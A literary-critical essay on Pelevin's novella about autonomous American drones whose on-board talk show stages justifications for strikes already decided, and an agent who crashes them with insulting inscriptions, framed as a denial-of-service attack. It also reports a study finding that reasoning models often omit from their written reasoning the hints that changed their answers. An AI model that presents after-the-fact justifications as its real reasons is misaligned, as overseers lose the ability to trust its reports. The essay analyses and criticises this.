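# Victor Pelevin's novella "The Zenith Codes of Al-Efesbi" and its self-justifying drones

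## The novella, its author and its story

"The Zenith Codes of Al-Efesbi" (Зенитные кодексы Аль-Эфесби) is a satirical novella by the Russian writer Victor Pelevin, published in December 2010 in his collection *Pineapple Water for the Fair Lady*. Its hero is Savely Skotenkov, a struggling Moscow intellectual. The FSB, Russia's security service, sends him to Afghanistan, where he brings down American combat drones by writing on the ground. The drones pick their own targets, and each carries a public-relations component that presents the decision to fire as a television talk show. Skotenkov writes provocations that this component cannot answer well enough. The search for a reply overloads the system, and the drone crashes.

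Pelevin, born in Moscow in 1962, took a degree in electromechanical engineering before turning to fiction. He made his name with the novels *Chapayev and Void* (1996) and *Generation P* (1999), and he rarely gives interviews or appears in public. In *Пелевин и несвобода*, the Russian edition of her study *Pelevin and Unfreedom*, Sofya Khagi (2023) ranks him among the most prominent post-Soviet authors and notes that he has been translated into English more often than the others. She calls his manner "social-metaphysical fantasy", which combines parody, black humour and close observation of daily life with the occult. In her reading, his target extends beyond Russia to a worldwide order of advanced technology and heavy consumption in which people accept control because it is comfortable. This reading is relevant to the novella, whose weapons draw on American daytime television.

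### The book and its editions

The collection has two parts with mirrored titles. "Gods and Mechanisms" holds two novellas, "Operation 'Burning Bush'" followed by "The Zenith Codes". "Mechanisms and Gods" holds three shorter pieces, "The Shadow Contemplator", "Thuggee" and "Hotel of Good Incarnations". Tomas Čenys (2019), in *Интертекстовый анализ сборника рассказов Виктора Пелевина «Ананасная вода для прекрасной дамы»*, finds the same mirroring throughout the book, starting with its title. The fair lady comes from the poet Alexander Blok's idealised Beautiful Lady. The pineapple water comes from a 1915 poem by Vladimir Mayakovsky, who says he would rather serve it to whores in a bar than live to please the well-fed. The subtitle is *War and Peace*, which Pelevin spells with an @ sign and a letter that Russian dropped after the Revolution.

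The two novellas of the first part share a plot. Osmukhina (2026), in *Мифопоэтический контекст книги В. О. Пелевина «Ананасная вода для прекрасной дамы»*, describes it as a quarrel between Russia and the United States in which a man with an unusual gift becomes an instrument. In "Burning Bush" the man is Semyon Levitan, an English teacher from Odessa who can imitate a famous Soviet radio announcer. The FSB takes him and has him speak as God to President George W. Bush through a transmitter in the president's tooth. In "The Zenith Codes of Al-Efesbi" the man is Skotenkov, whose gift is for writing prose.

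The title is hard to translate. *Zenitnye*, formed from the word for zenith, is the everyday Russian adjective for anti-aircraft guns, and a *kodeks* is a code of law, not a cipher (*kod*). "Anti-Aircraft Codes" is therefore closer to what a Russian hears first, while "Zenith Codes" keeps the reference to the sky. Paweł Łaniewski's 2018 article *Dekonstrukcja myśli neoimperialnej w Ananasowym napoju dla pięknej damy Wiktora Pielewina* uses two Polish titles for the novella, one meaning "anti-aircraft codes" and the other "anti-missile tables". He quotes the collection from Ewa Rojewska-Olejarczuk's Polish translation, published in Warsaw by W.A.B. in 2013.

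In Russia the book reached the longlist of the Big Book, a national literary prize, and it has stayed in print. The publisher Eksmo reissued it as Pelevin (2026), *Ананасная вода для прекрасной дамы*. The blurb uses the drones as a selling point, describing the book as a *War and Peace* for an age that has neither war nor peace, with drones hovering over a reader nobody needs.

The novella is not in Pelevin's earlier collection *P5: Farewell Songs of the Political Pygmies of Pindostan* (2008), which holds five other stories.

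### Drones and leaks in 2010

Pelevin's Afghanistan closely resembles the one in the news in 2010, the year the book came out. The United States had flown armed drones there since October 2001, and human crews still operated them from ground stations, many on bases in America. The crews watched the video feed, discussed what they saw, and fired.

That kind of talk had just become public. On 5 April 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, released the gun-sight video of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad in July 2007 that killed about a dozen people, including two employees of the Reuters news agency. Viewers could hear the crews' remarks as they fired. The site published some 75,000 American military reports from Afghanistan on 25 July and almost 400,000 from Iraq on 22 October. It began publishing American diplomatic cables on 28 November, probably too late to have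 shaped a book that was in the shops in December. The April video looks like the closest model for the novella's events, though it shows a helicopter over Iraq and Pelevin writes about drones over Afghanistan.

In the story, recordings of drone operators at work keep appearing on WikiLeaks, and the operators develop an illness called "WikiLeaks syndrome". Łaniewski lists its symptoms: paralysing stress, slow reactions because the operator reconsiders every decision several times, and a refusal to act without a superior's explicit consent. Much of this would count as caution outside the novella, but Pelevin's American commanders treat it as a loss of fighting power. Then hackers take over the controls, and American missiles kill several senior NATO officials.

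The Americans solve both problems by removing the operator. The new drone, the Freedom Liberator, has no operator whom a leak could frighten and no remote link for an enemy to seize. It also has nobody whose deliberations the public could hear, and the talk shows fill that gap.

### From Moscow to Kandahar

Skotenkov comes from the Oryol region, south of Moscow, and was a small child when the Soviet Union fell apart. In Moscow he writes lyric poems and criticism, advises politicians, tries marketing and some revolutionary work, and drifts between loyalty to the state and opposition to it. He also coins slogans, of which Łaniewski cites "Goy pride", for the nationalists' annual Russian March, and "Orthodox economy", for the economic model Skotenkov thinks Russia, Ukraine and Greece share.

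Skotenkov teaches his one serious idea in a course at the Diplomatic Academy called "Fundamentals of Cryptodiscourse". He tells his students that every diplomatic statement has two levels, a formal one that deals in facts and geopolitics and an essential one that conveys the real message. In his example, a Baltic diplomat at an embassy reception remarks that, in broad historical perspective, Stalin equals Hitler and today's Russia is the heir of a fascist state. Skotenkov explains that on the essential level, the diplomat has told his Russian listener to get down on all fours, carry him into Europe, and clean his boots for ten euro cents a day.

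Skotenkov thinks Russian diplomacy fails because Russian diplomats know only the second level and respond there immediately. Pelevin gives the opposing opinion to Sergei Lavrov, the real foreign minister, who considers the blunt register a strength. Skotenkov considers it a habit left over from a century when Moscow had tanks and divisions in Europe to back it up. Ironically, he later fights successfully in the desert with texts that are angry abuse of America and almost purely second-level.

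Skotenkov, the lecturer, becomes a fighter because he loses nearly everything he has trading currencies. He trusted the forecasts in the leading English-language media, and he blames America. The novella also contains a grander explanation, which Marina Kamratova (2014) quotes at length in *Тоталитарные системы прошлого и настоящего*. American military psychologists, who are designing a psychological attack on him, suppose that the end of the "Evil Empire" coincided for him with expulsion from the magic garden of childhood, so that he holds America responsible for the sorrows of adult life, including death. The lost savings are the simpler motive, and the story returns to them at the end.

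The FSB recruits Skotenkov, trains him at its own higher school, and sends him to Afghanistan on a Turkish passport. The insurgents know him as Saul Al-Efesbi. Any Russian reader will hear "ef-es-be", the three letters of the FSB, in this name. The biography gives a deadpan explanation that it means "Saul from Ephesus", an ancient city in what is now Turkey, and most likely has to do with the passport. Kamratova calls Skotenkov a former foreign intelligence officer in one place and an FSB man in another. These are separate services in Russia, and his new name points to the FSB. For "Saul", Čenys suggests Saul of Tarsus, the persecutor of Christians who became the apostle Paul.

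The surname Skotenkov recalls *skot*, which means cattle or, as an insult, a brute. Čenys links the name to Skotinin, the pig-loving landowner in Denis Fonvizin's eighteenth-century comedy *The Minor*. Skotenkov also tries keeping pigs, but his pig dies of melancholy.

In Afghanistan he travels by donkey, and the biography compares his arrival in Kandahar with Christ's entry into Jerusalem. He leaves texts where the drones will read them, and the texts bring down one drone after another. The Americans respond with anti-codes, leaflets written to break his mind.

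Accounts of the plot differ on how this ends. In the more detailed version, Afghan heroin producers gather the leaflets in the desert and use them to wrap heroin that is sent to Russia. The Russian authorities conclude that Washington is preparing a revolution with drug addicts as its foot soldiers. The two sides agree that the leaflets will stop and the FSB will recall its man. Gallerix's *A summary of "Pineapple Water for a Beautiful Lady" by Viktor Pelevin*, a short machine-translated digest, reports only that the leaflets worked and Skotenkov went home. The heroin version is the better one to follow because it supplies the steps missing from the digest and is consistent with it. If it is right, the leaflets succeed by accident, frightening a government when they were meant to drive one reader mad.

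He lives in his native village. According to Gallerix, his home there is a barn and he quarrels with the local authorities. He decides to write his memoirs, and the CIA abducts him.

### A biography and a forged confession

Pelevin tells the story in two parts. The first, "Freedom Liberator", is a third-person mock biography. The second, "Soviet Requiem", is a shorter first-person monologue by a prisoner of the CIA.

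The biographer describes Skotenkov through other people's words, and Čenys shows that he changes depending on who is quoted. He is by turns a disappointed member of the intelligentsia, a marketer, an intelligence officer, a mujahid, a pensioner and a fallen titan. In one quotation he is "Stirlitz in a green turban", after the Soviet television spy who worked under cover in Nazi Berlin. In others he is compared to film actors in particular roles. Some of the sources do not exist, including a "Qatari investor" whose remarks are set in a different typeface.

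The biography has a sentence to the effect that all unhappy families are unhappy alike. Čenys traces it to Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Ada*, which deliberately reverses the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. A reader who doesn't recognize the source could take the line for a misquotation of Tolstoy.

"Soviet Requiem" is even more doubtful. Pelevin attributes it to Skotenkov, but Kamratova reports that the novella also describes it as a CIA forgery imitating "German Requiem", a story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges from a 1949 collection. Borges's narrator, Otto Dietrich zur Linde, is a Nazi awaiting execution for his crimes. On his last night he recalls his heroic ancestors, takes stock of his life and predicts the future of mankind.

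Skotenkov's monologue follows that outline closely. Like zur Linde, he goes back to his ancestors, but he goes much further, to the forebears of the human species. He is also waiting for a sentence, an operation on his brain that will change how he reasons. He expects the Americans to take him into their tribe rather than take revenge. By the end he is roughly back where his troubles began, as a compulsive currency trader who suffers at every movement of the euro against the dollar.

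Kamratova points out a difference between the two prisoners. Zur Linde drove a Jewish poet in his camp to madness and suicide, whereas Skotenkov, according to the novella, was not even a nationalist. If the CIA did write "Soviet Requiem", modelling Skotenkov on zur Linde slanders him, because it likens a man who attacked machines to one who tortured prisoners.

Other details are consistent with forgery but do not prove it. The monologue discusses Soviet life in the 1960s, which Skotenkov was born too late to have seen. Its narrator calls the CIA his enemies of yesterday, as though his conversion had already happened. He reports that the agency's Kabul station had code-named him *krysolov*, "rat-catcher", which is also the Russian name for the Pied Piper, and observes that he was the one caught like a rat. However, forgers usually flatter their employers, and this document describes the CIA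 altering a prisoner's brain. Pelevin leaves open whether the agency holds Skotenkov and writes in his name or never had him at all. The Gallerix digest ends cautiously, perhaps by luck, with his disappearance.

The doubt affects some parts of the novella more than others. Kamratova's quotations about the drones come from pages 185 to 216 of the 2011 Eksmo edition, while those from the prison come from pages 232 to 234. The drones are therefore part of the biography, and a reader can take their workings as settled within the fiction, whatever becomes of the man who defeated them. The interrogator, the operation and the suffering currency trader are known only from the disputed monologue. A note at the front of the book warns that Pelevin does not necessarily share the religious, political, "pharmacological" or other opinions of his characters and narrators.

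## How the drones choose targets and how words bring them down

The Freedom Liberator is the Americans' solution to WikiLeaks syndrome and to hackers at the controls. *The Borges Subtext in Pelevin's "Soviet Requiem"* (Portice, 2022) identifies another symptom of the syndrome, a reluctance to discuss decisions openly, which seriously handicaps a crew whose members have to tell one another what they think they see.

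Better encryption might have kept the hackers out, and tighter secrecy might have stopped the leaks. Pelevin's Americans get rid of the operator instead.

### A drone that decides alone

A neural network, software that learns from examples, replaces the operator. It looks for targets, decides whether to strike and fires, all without human involvement. Gallerix's *"The Zenith Codes of Al-Efesbi" by Victor Pelevin, summary*, an unsigned, machine-translated text, adds that the network imitates the combined judgement of the most experienced American military experts. That would fit a Pentagon expert's later remark, quoted by Portice, that the mind formed in a falling drone is "collective and American".

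According to the biographer, the change makes the drones many times more effective and leads them to kill fewer people by accident. The second claim is somewhat suspect because it depends on who counts as an accidental victim, and a component of the drone helps decide that.

### The talk show on board

The autonomous drone still keeps a record of its decisions. Because that record can leak, the Americans make it fit for the public to see. According to Portice, the drone stores its firing calculations as an American television talk show. The media module assembles the show from archived broadcasts, and the simulated participants have a discussion that leads up to the strike.

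Portice translates one of the drones' speeches. The speaker finds it terrible to have to fire at a living person. Then he thinks of "our boys over there", whom the target's bullets could hit, and of the grenade or pistol the target might have in his pocket. He concludes that this "practically impossible decision must nevertheless be made".

The speaker treats the man as a threat because his pocket might contain a weapon, but offers no evidence that it does. After such a performance, the biographer remarks, nobody could blame the deaths of civilians on anyone but the dead civilians. This is the reason for doubting the improved casualty figures. If a passer-by counts as a threat because he might have a pistol, fewer deaths will be recorded as accidental even if the drone kills the same people.

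The show does not influence the strike. The network makes the decision, which Portice calls inevitable, and the show's participants only act it out. The media module does the job of an ordinary army's press office, but it is part of the same neural network that flies the aircraft.

Portice also connects the show with Skotenkov's lectures on cryptodiscourse. The participants speak only on the formal level, where everyone is humane and regretful, and their manner conceals the purpose of what they say. Skotenkov has spent years teaching diplomats to hear the other level, and this experience prepares him to attack a machine in Afghanistan that can talk on only one of the two levels.

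### One attack from start to finish

According to Gallerix, he uses an ordinary can of spray paint to write huge English words on the rocky ground. English makes sense because the module has to draw its answers from an archive of American television.

When a drone passes over, its camera picks up the inscription, and presumably anyone who watched a leaked recording would see it too. According to the biographer, a zenith code should fill the average viewer with indignation, disgust and an angry desire to give a decent rebuke, which the talk show has to supply.

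The module searches its archive for a suitable reply and doesn't find one. It changes the search criteria slightly and tries again, with the same result. As the searches continue, the load on the whole system rises until the drone can no longer control its flight and crashes.

The biography opens with a small monument in Skotenkov's home village that shows this last moment. At first glance, an aircraft is diving at a defenceless man, but the dive is too steep for the aircraft to pull out. The biographer generously reads the monument as a tribute to strength of spirit, though the moment it shows is the result of a failed archive search.

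The attack works because the module cannot let the programme continue without a reply, and because it uses computing power that the drone needs to stay in the air. A limit on the number of searches, or a separate processor for the talk show, would probably have stopped Skotenkov. The nearest equivalent in computer security is a denial-of-service attack, in which an input that takes little effort to produce creates so much work that the system can no longer do its job.

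Gallerix instead attributes the failure to complex logic problems, which overload the computer and give it an emotional breakdown. This sounds more like the old science-fiction scene in which a hero destroys a computer by telling it a paradox. The codes that Portice and Kamratova quote contain abuse, threats and some criticism of capitalism, but no paradoxes, so the difficulty lies in finding something to say on television rather than in solving a logic problem.

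### Killing a short-seller

One of the codes in Kamratova's article shows the difficulty. It begins with the claim that anyone who has fathered a son, planted a tree or killed a short-seller from Wall Street can say at the end of his days that he has not lived in vain. According to the code, killing a currency speculator from the City of London also counts with Allah. Killing the chief financial analyst of a hedge fund in the Cayman Islands is best of all, but Allah grants that consolation to very few.

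Pelevin adds a deadpan footnote defining short-selling as a kind of speculation that causes sharp jumps in share and currency prices. More exactly, a short-seller borrows something and sells it, hoping to profit by buying it back for less. In the opening, Skotenkov adapts a Russian saying that a man should build a house, plant a tree and raise a son, replacing the house with a murder.

To rebuke the text well, a talk-show guest would have to defend the intended victims as well as condemn the call to kill them. In 2010, two years after the financial crisis, an American audience was unlikely to warm to a defence of hedge funds in the Cayman Islands. A guest who admitted that many people were angry with Wall Street would be partly agreeing with an incitement to murder. A joke would treat the murder lightly, and silence would leave the text unanswered in the recording. A quick-witted human host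 might still get through the segment, but the module has to build its answer from things people have already said on television, and few of them are likely to have had to explain why an offshore financial analyst should not be killed.

The code also has a private meaning, which depends on how Skotenkov lost his money, and accounts of that differ. Gallerix reports that he sold his flat and put the money into European currencies, then was wiped out by a coordinated hedge fund attack. In that case he is calling for the deaths of the people who ruined him. Portice writes that he lost his savings trying to short the euro, which would make him a short-seller and the code hypocritical. The Gallerix summary is generally the weaker source, but its version better explains his choice of enemy.

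### Replies that prove the insult

Another code, which Portice translates, makes the module's replies count against it. The text addresses the reader as the dishonourable son of Ronald McDonald and a hamburger. It compares him to a French goose, force-fed since childhood through an electronic tube until his brain became a lump of self-righteous fat. It says that plasma screens projected his most sacred desires into him, that hordes of people working for profit calculate his choices, and that he knows the world only through headlines from "Faux News". It ends by asking whether he seriously thinks he can tell the proud sons of the desert anything about freedom.

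The accusation that the speaker can only repeat what was on a screen is a crude description of an average American viewer, but it is nearly accurate for the media module, which consists of television. Any answer the module takes from its archive supports the accusation. The module can hardly avoid the subject of freedom, because the aircraft carrying it is called the Freedom Liberator.

Kamratova quotes a shorter code that works in a similar way. According to the code, infidels boast that censorship is a cage nobody can put their media in, but it is actually a skeleton nobody can take out of those media. To answer this, a media module would first have to check whether its answer was fit to broadcast.

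These texts are hard to read closely because the Russian doesn't reproduce the words Skotenkov wrote on the ground. According to Portice, Skotenkov composes in English, an associate translates him badly into Arabic, the Arabic reaches the "Qatari investor", and the biographer somehow obtains the result and gives it in Russian. The solemn, scriptural tone may come largely from the translations. Without them, Portice thinks, the codes would look like any other rant on the internet. If so, they could still overload the drones, since an internet rant can also be hard to answer politely, but Skotenkov is a less impressive writer than his legend suggests.

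### The triangle

Skotenkov's inscriptions form a triangle on the ground. In a passage that Kamratova quotes, one of his comrades explains to another that a likeness of God's eye appears only when all three texts are in the drone's lenses. According to the comrade, the "steel birds" see the truth through this eye, which kills them.

The overload mechanism may explain more simply why the fighters insist on having all three texts in the frame. A drone that sees three texts at once would need three rebuttals, so its load would rise faster, though this is a guess. The short-seller and Ronald McDonald codes may even belong to the same triangle, since both come only a few pages before the report on the dying drones' minds.

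The fighter and the engineer would agree that bringing down a drone takes three texts, all of which it must see, but they would disagree about why this works. The fighter thinks the drone falls because the inscriptions are true. In the technical account, a lie would work just as well if American television had no good answer to it.

An eye in a triangle is an old Christian image of divine providence. It also appears above the unfinished pyramid on the back of the American one-dollar bill, which makes it a fitting shape for a man ruined by the currency markets to paint in the desert, whether or not Pelevin had the banknote in mind.

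### Why a filter would have helped

The zenith codes work only if the drone can see them clearly and read English, so a drone with a dirty lens would fly on unharmed. The codes do not hide the fighters or make a person look like a rock, and the targeting network makes no error of recognition.

Swear words alone would be a poor weapon against a drone with a political correctness filter, because a filter that recognised an insult could delete, blur or ignore it using very little computing power. Skotenkov's method is therefore not well described as defeating such a filter. Portice is right that the drones work in a hygienic, politically correct language, but he comes close to the filter description when he adds that the messages are insulting enough to overload them.

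The drone falls because its designers require it to answer the insult in a way that satisfies a television audience. Rudeness makes this harder, because the module cannot be rude in return. A blunt reply in Lavrov's style, which Skotenkov disliked in Russian diplomats, would save the aircraft at once, as would ignoring the insult.

The last code in the novella, and the only one given in English, fits this explanation less well. Portice finds it barely intelligible and not funny at all, yet it sends a drone into the Chinese consulate in Kabul and causes an international scandal. If near-gibberish can bring down a drone, the wit and economics of the earlier codes may never have been necessary. Portice thinks Pelevin uses the English text to reveal how banal Skotenkov's gift is. An obscure insult may also be especially hard to rebut, because the module cannot identify what a decent answer would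 have to address. In either case, the drone crashes because the module has no reply, and the text doesn't have to be as good as Skotenkov's admirers would like to think.

### The Americans answer back

The first American countermeasure tries to improve the show rather than change the targeting system. According to Gallerix, engineers add authoritative virtual hosts with the faces of Oprah Winfrey, then the most famous talk-show host in America, and Arnold Schwarzenegger, the film star who was governor of California when the book came out. The idea makes some sense, because if the archive has no worthy reply, a popular enough presenter might make an ordinary one seem worthy and end the search.

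In the same account, Skotenkov responds by making his texts more complicated and finding new linguistic loopholes, and the drones begin to drop their supplies at random or ram embassies. Neither Portice nor Kamratova mentions Winfrey or Schwarzenegger, so the summary is the only source for the celebrity hosts. The crashes into diplomatic buildings are better supported, because Portice describes the one at the Chinese consulate. He connects it with NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese mission in Belgrade, which Pelevin has in effect moved to Kabul.

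When better television fails, the Americans turn from the drone to the writer, Skotenkov. To create the anti-codes, which Kamratova quotes at some length, experts first study his work for signs of psychological weakness. They decide to keep reminding him of what he is trying to forget: that he is only a man on a business trip from a kleptocracy, not a noble warrior of the desert, and that unless he is a thief or an official there, he has fewer real rights than a squirrel or a wild boar in a European forest.

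The designers turn this into a "combat" kit of leaflets based on Russian folklore and carefully planned images. They expect the kit to act on the main inhibitions of the Russian mind at three levels, which they call metacultural, social and mystical. Gallerix adds that the leaflets mock Russian officials and corruption, and combine high-quality printing with deliberate spelling mistakes to show contempt for the reader.

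The rule that has been destroying the Americans' aircraft doesn't apply to leaflets. Nobody has to broadcast a leaflet on a talk show, so its writers can be as insulting as Skotenkov and aim at what hurts him. For once, the Americans answer him on the level he calls essential.

It is less certain how the leaflets then reach Russia. In one version, heroin producers find them in the desert and use them as wrapping paper. In the longer Gallerix summary, the Americans pack the leaflets with heroin and drop both from drones, which would make the Russian government's fear of an American plot involving drug addicts much more reasonable. The wrapping-paper version fits the rest of the campaign better, because the Americans designed the leaflets to work on one particular reader in Afghanistan, who didn't need heroin to understand them.

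## What the story mocks in the idea of an ethical machine

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral rules or moral judgement into machines that act on their own. The Freedom Liberator instead produces what amounts to a television programme, in which a speaker agonises over the shot before he agrees to it. A committee that had ordered a drone with a conscience could watch the recording and wrongly conclude that it had received one.

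### A debate that cannot change the result

Magun (2017), in *Viktor Pelevin's Postmodern Apocalypse*, describes the media module as the system that justifies each shot to American taxpayers. It addresses them because they can stop paying for the drones if the recordings disgust them, while the man on the ground has no such power. The network decides separately whether to shoot, so a guest on the module's programme who pleaded brilliantly for the target's life would improve the programme but not save him.

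The companion novella, "Burning Bush", has a political version of this. Colonel Dobrosvet, the FSB's mystic, explains the American religious right's belief that God has chosen America. In a passage Łaniewski quotes, he says it follows that everything America does is right, moral and just, simply because America does it. A machine with a large archive can defend a conclusion that is certain in advance, because it only has to find the wording.

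While Pelevin was writing, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin was proposing nearly the opposite. Arkin described his "ethical governor" in a US Army-funded technical report in 2007 and in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes an attack.

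The governor first checks the proposed shot against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a single violation blocks it. If there is none, the governor checks for an obligation to attack, such as an order that covers this kind of target. Without one, the robot does not fire. Finally, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and protected buildings, searches for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it, and blocks the shot if the harm is still out of proportion to the military gain. Arkin's team tested this in a simulation of a 2006 case from Afghanistan, in which a drone finds Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The rules protected cemeteries, so the governor blocked the shot.

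No source shows that Pelevin knew of this work. The comparison is still useful, because Arkin's governor can stop a shot without having to be eloquent, a power that the eloquent media module lacks. The hesitant operators with WikiLeaks syndrome behave rather like Arkin's governor, and the American commanders in the novella get rid of the kind of reluctance that Arkin wanted to install.

Arkin also argued that a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until somebody shoots at it. The speaker on the talk show doesn't use this argument. He pleads a danger to soldiers elsewhere, which excuses an unmanned aircraft on the same grounds as a frightened infantryman.

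Some of the satire does apply to Arkin's design. The governor depends on labels such as "combatant" and "civilian", and critics including the computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that no sensor could supply these reliably. If the drone has already classed a passer-by as armed because of what his pocket might hold, a governor could find no violation and approve the same shot. Arkin hoped that robots would eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. The biographer in Pelevin's story reports exactly that improvement, but his account is hard to believe.

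Fifteen years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a gap between stated and real reasons in working AI systems, though this is no evidence of what Pelevin had in mind. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

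These models only partly resemble the drone. Nobody asked them to hide the hint, and their written reasoning can still affect the answer. Pelevin's Americans install the talk show because it will sound good whatever the network has decided.

### A mind that lasts a few seconds

So far the drones have had no mind that could have a conscience. One appears on page 191 of the 2011 edition, in a passage Kamratova quotes. Before every drone is destroyed, a real artificial intellect emerges, "group and American" in origin. For the few seconds in which the aircraft tumbles towards the ground, the intellect suffers inexpressibly from the unjust insult it has received. Pelevin compares this to a forced childbirth in which a mother flying proudly through the sky plunges to earth and her newborn child, a genius, dies with her.

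In this passage, the birth of this mind is the technical cause of the crash, but elsewhere the biographer blames the overload. The two explanations are compatible if the runaway search for a reply creates the mind.

"Group" could refer to the pooled judgement of military experts that the network imitates, or to the crowd of simulated talk-show guests. In either case, the mind's only recorded feeling is grievance, and it spends its whole life offended. The drone may have killed many people before it met Skotenkov, and someone who hoped that a conscious machine would also be moral might expect it to think of them instead.

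Kamratova connects the passage with the fighter's belief that the drones see the truth and die of it, and she too thinks that awareness of a truth kills the intellect at once. This reading is too generous to the codes, because a mind that suffers from an unjust insult has not accepted the insult as true. Sometimes the drone would be right to call the insult unjust. Magun quotes a fragment in English that begins "greenspan bernanke jewish" and goes on to a bracketed list of conspiracy theories. Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke were successive chairmen of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. A reader who enjoys the Ronald McDonald code may well side with the drone here.

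The novella also alludes to the theories of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose, and raises the questions of whether a machine can suffer and whether anyone could give it a soul. In 1950 Turing, an English mathematician, proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An examiner exchanges messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. For Turing's purposes, the answer is yes if the machine is mistaken for the person often enough.

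One objection was that a machine could produce the right words without feeling anything. Turing replied that nobody can directly inspect another person's feelings, and that people usually settle for "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Others objected that thinking requires a soul, which only God can give. Turing answered that God could give one to a machine, and that its builders would no more usurp His power than parents do by having children. Pelevin's image of the drone as a mother in labour resembles this comparison, though he may not have taken it from Turing.

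Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, argued against thinking computers in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He started from a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct a true statement about whole numbers that a given set of mechanical rules cannot prove. The method works for any consistent set of rules strong enough to cover ordinary arithmetic. Penrose added that a mathematician who understands the rules and trusts them can see that the statement is true. He concluded that mathematical understanding cannot consist of following rules, and that no computer program can reproduce it. He suspected that this understanding depends on the quantum physics of the brain. The usual reply is that the mathematician can be sure of the statement only if she knows the rules are consistent, and people may not know that about whatever rules their own brains follow.

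In the novella, a mind appears while the drones search an archive again and again. If Penrose is right, this should be impossible, because such searching is only computation. Turing's test would also miss this mind, which really suffers but has no time to send the examiner a message. A casual judge might instead think there was somebody behind the talk show, when there is nobody. The joke is a little unfair to Turing, because his examiner can ask questions rather than only watch.

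Pelevin returned to the problem a year later in his novel *S.N.U.F.F.* (2011). Its narrator, Damilola Karpov, shoots newsreels with an unmanned flying camera and lives with an android called Kaya. In *Artificial Intelligence and Victor Pelevin*, Bugaeva (2023) shows how Karpov keeps asking whether the "Chinese room" in Kaya's head contains a conscious mind. The phrase comes from a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters. He seems fluent to people outside, but he understands none of the Chinese.

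The media module is nearly a Chinese room that uses American television as its instructions, and a zenith code is a question those instructions don't cover. In Bugaeva's reading, *S.N.U.F.F.* never settles whether Kaya is conscious. The account of the falling drones treats them as conscious with much more confidence. Pelevin need not share that confidence, since the disclaimer at the front of the collection applies to metaphysical opinions too.

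### The same treatment for people

Kaya tells Karpov that he is no freer than she is, because chemistry sets his route just as a program sets hers. She says that when he thinks he is walking towards happiness, a chemical computer is carrying out the command "take sugar" so that it can move on to "rejoice 5 seconds". In the earlier novella, the Americans treat Skotenkov roughly as if this were true.

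His own course on cryptodiscourse prepares the reader for the drones by describing diplomats who talk in much the same way. Čenys reads the course as a parody of Mikhail Bakhtin, the Russian theorist who studied how the form of utterances varies with the kind of exchange. The story presents the course through a student's garbled notes, which adds to the comedy.

In a drone strike, the regretful talk-show discussion is the formal level and the missile is the essential one. Unlike the Baltic diplomat's insult at the embassy reception, which his Russian listener has to notice, the essential level here has to stay hidden from the taxpayers.

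The anti-codes do to a man what Skotenkov's codes do to drones. Their designers aim at the "inhibitory dominants" of the Russian mind. In early twentieth-century Russian physiology, a dominant is a centre of excitation that temporarily takes over the nervous system. Kamratova compares the plan with the method of zur Linde, the Nazi in Borges's "German Requiem", who believes that anything can drive a man mad if he can't stop thinking about it, and gives the example of someone who sees a map of Hungary day and night. The media module has the same weakness, because it cannot drop a subject. However, the leaflets have to contain some truth about Russia to hurt Skotenkov, whereas a code can bring down a drone even if it is false.

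In the version of the plot with the heroin wrappers, the strongest reaction comes from the Kremlin, which the designers never considered as a reader. According to Łaniewski, the Kremlin responds to the danger it believes it faces by launching a missile from a submarine in the Barents Sea and sabotaging the American stock exchange. Prices collapse within two days and the public panics. The Kremlin also discredits the leaders of the supposed revolution with online videos that show them masturbating or yawning. Łaniewski says that American military activity in the Middle East alarmed the Kremlin, and he doesn't mention the leaflets, but the supposed revolution fits the scare about drug addicts.

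This makes the Russian government look much like one of the drones. It finds a text meant for someone else, can't leave it unanswered, and escalates. The government is also doing to American investors what Skotenkov believes speculators did to him.

The operation in the CIA prison goes further than the leaflets, though it comes from the disputed monologue. In the passage Kamratova quotes from pages 232 and 233, guards will lead Skotenkov into a small room with a "hypocritical" red cross on the door and seat him on an iron chair. Electrodes at his temples and crown will deliver a few discharges to precisely chosen points in his brain. The interrogator promises that Skotenkov's personality will stay the same. Only his ability to think logically will be "modified", and his "mistrust of his neighbours" will vanish so completely that his captors can take off his shackles for good.

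Skotenkov doesn't believe the first part. He expects to feel nothing and to become another person. His view is easier to defend than the interrogator's, because he would lose most of what made him Skotenkov if he trusted everyone and couldn't reason as he used to. If the Americans had argued him out of his hatred of America, he would still have been able to change his mind again. They have given a drone the appearance of reasoning about its actions, and now they propose to make a man safe by interfering with his reasoning.

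Earlier in the monologue, on page 224, the prisoner describes language as something that came to humans from outside. He says his ancestors were hairy carrion eaters until a "demon of intelligence" taught them the magic of words. Magun traces this to Boris Porshnev, a Soviet historian who held that early humans used speech to hypnotise and control one another, and that modern humans emerged when they developed a way to resist it. If Porshnev is right, the ability to ignore an order or an insult is a large part of being human. The media module doesn't have this ability, and the operation might leave Skotenkov with very little of it.

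### Whether television is the real target

A sceptical reader could say that Pelevin is making fun of American television and Russian officials, with a drone as the prop, and that none of this is about machine ethics. Several scholarly readings point that way. Bobyleva's *Манипулятивные технологии масс-медиа как предмет литературной рефлексии* (2016) discusses the novella together with *S.N.U.F.F.* as fiction about the media and information war. Łaniewski sees American and Russian imperial ways of talking that undermine each other. Magun thinks Pelevin discredits every available political position at once.

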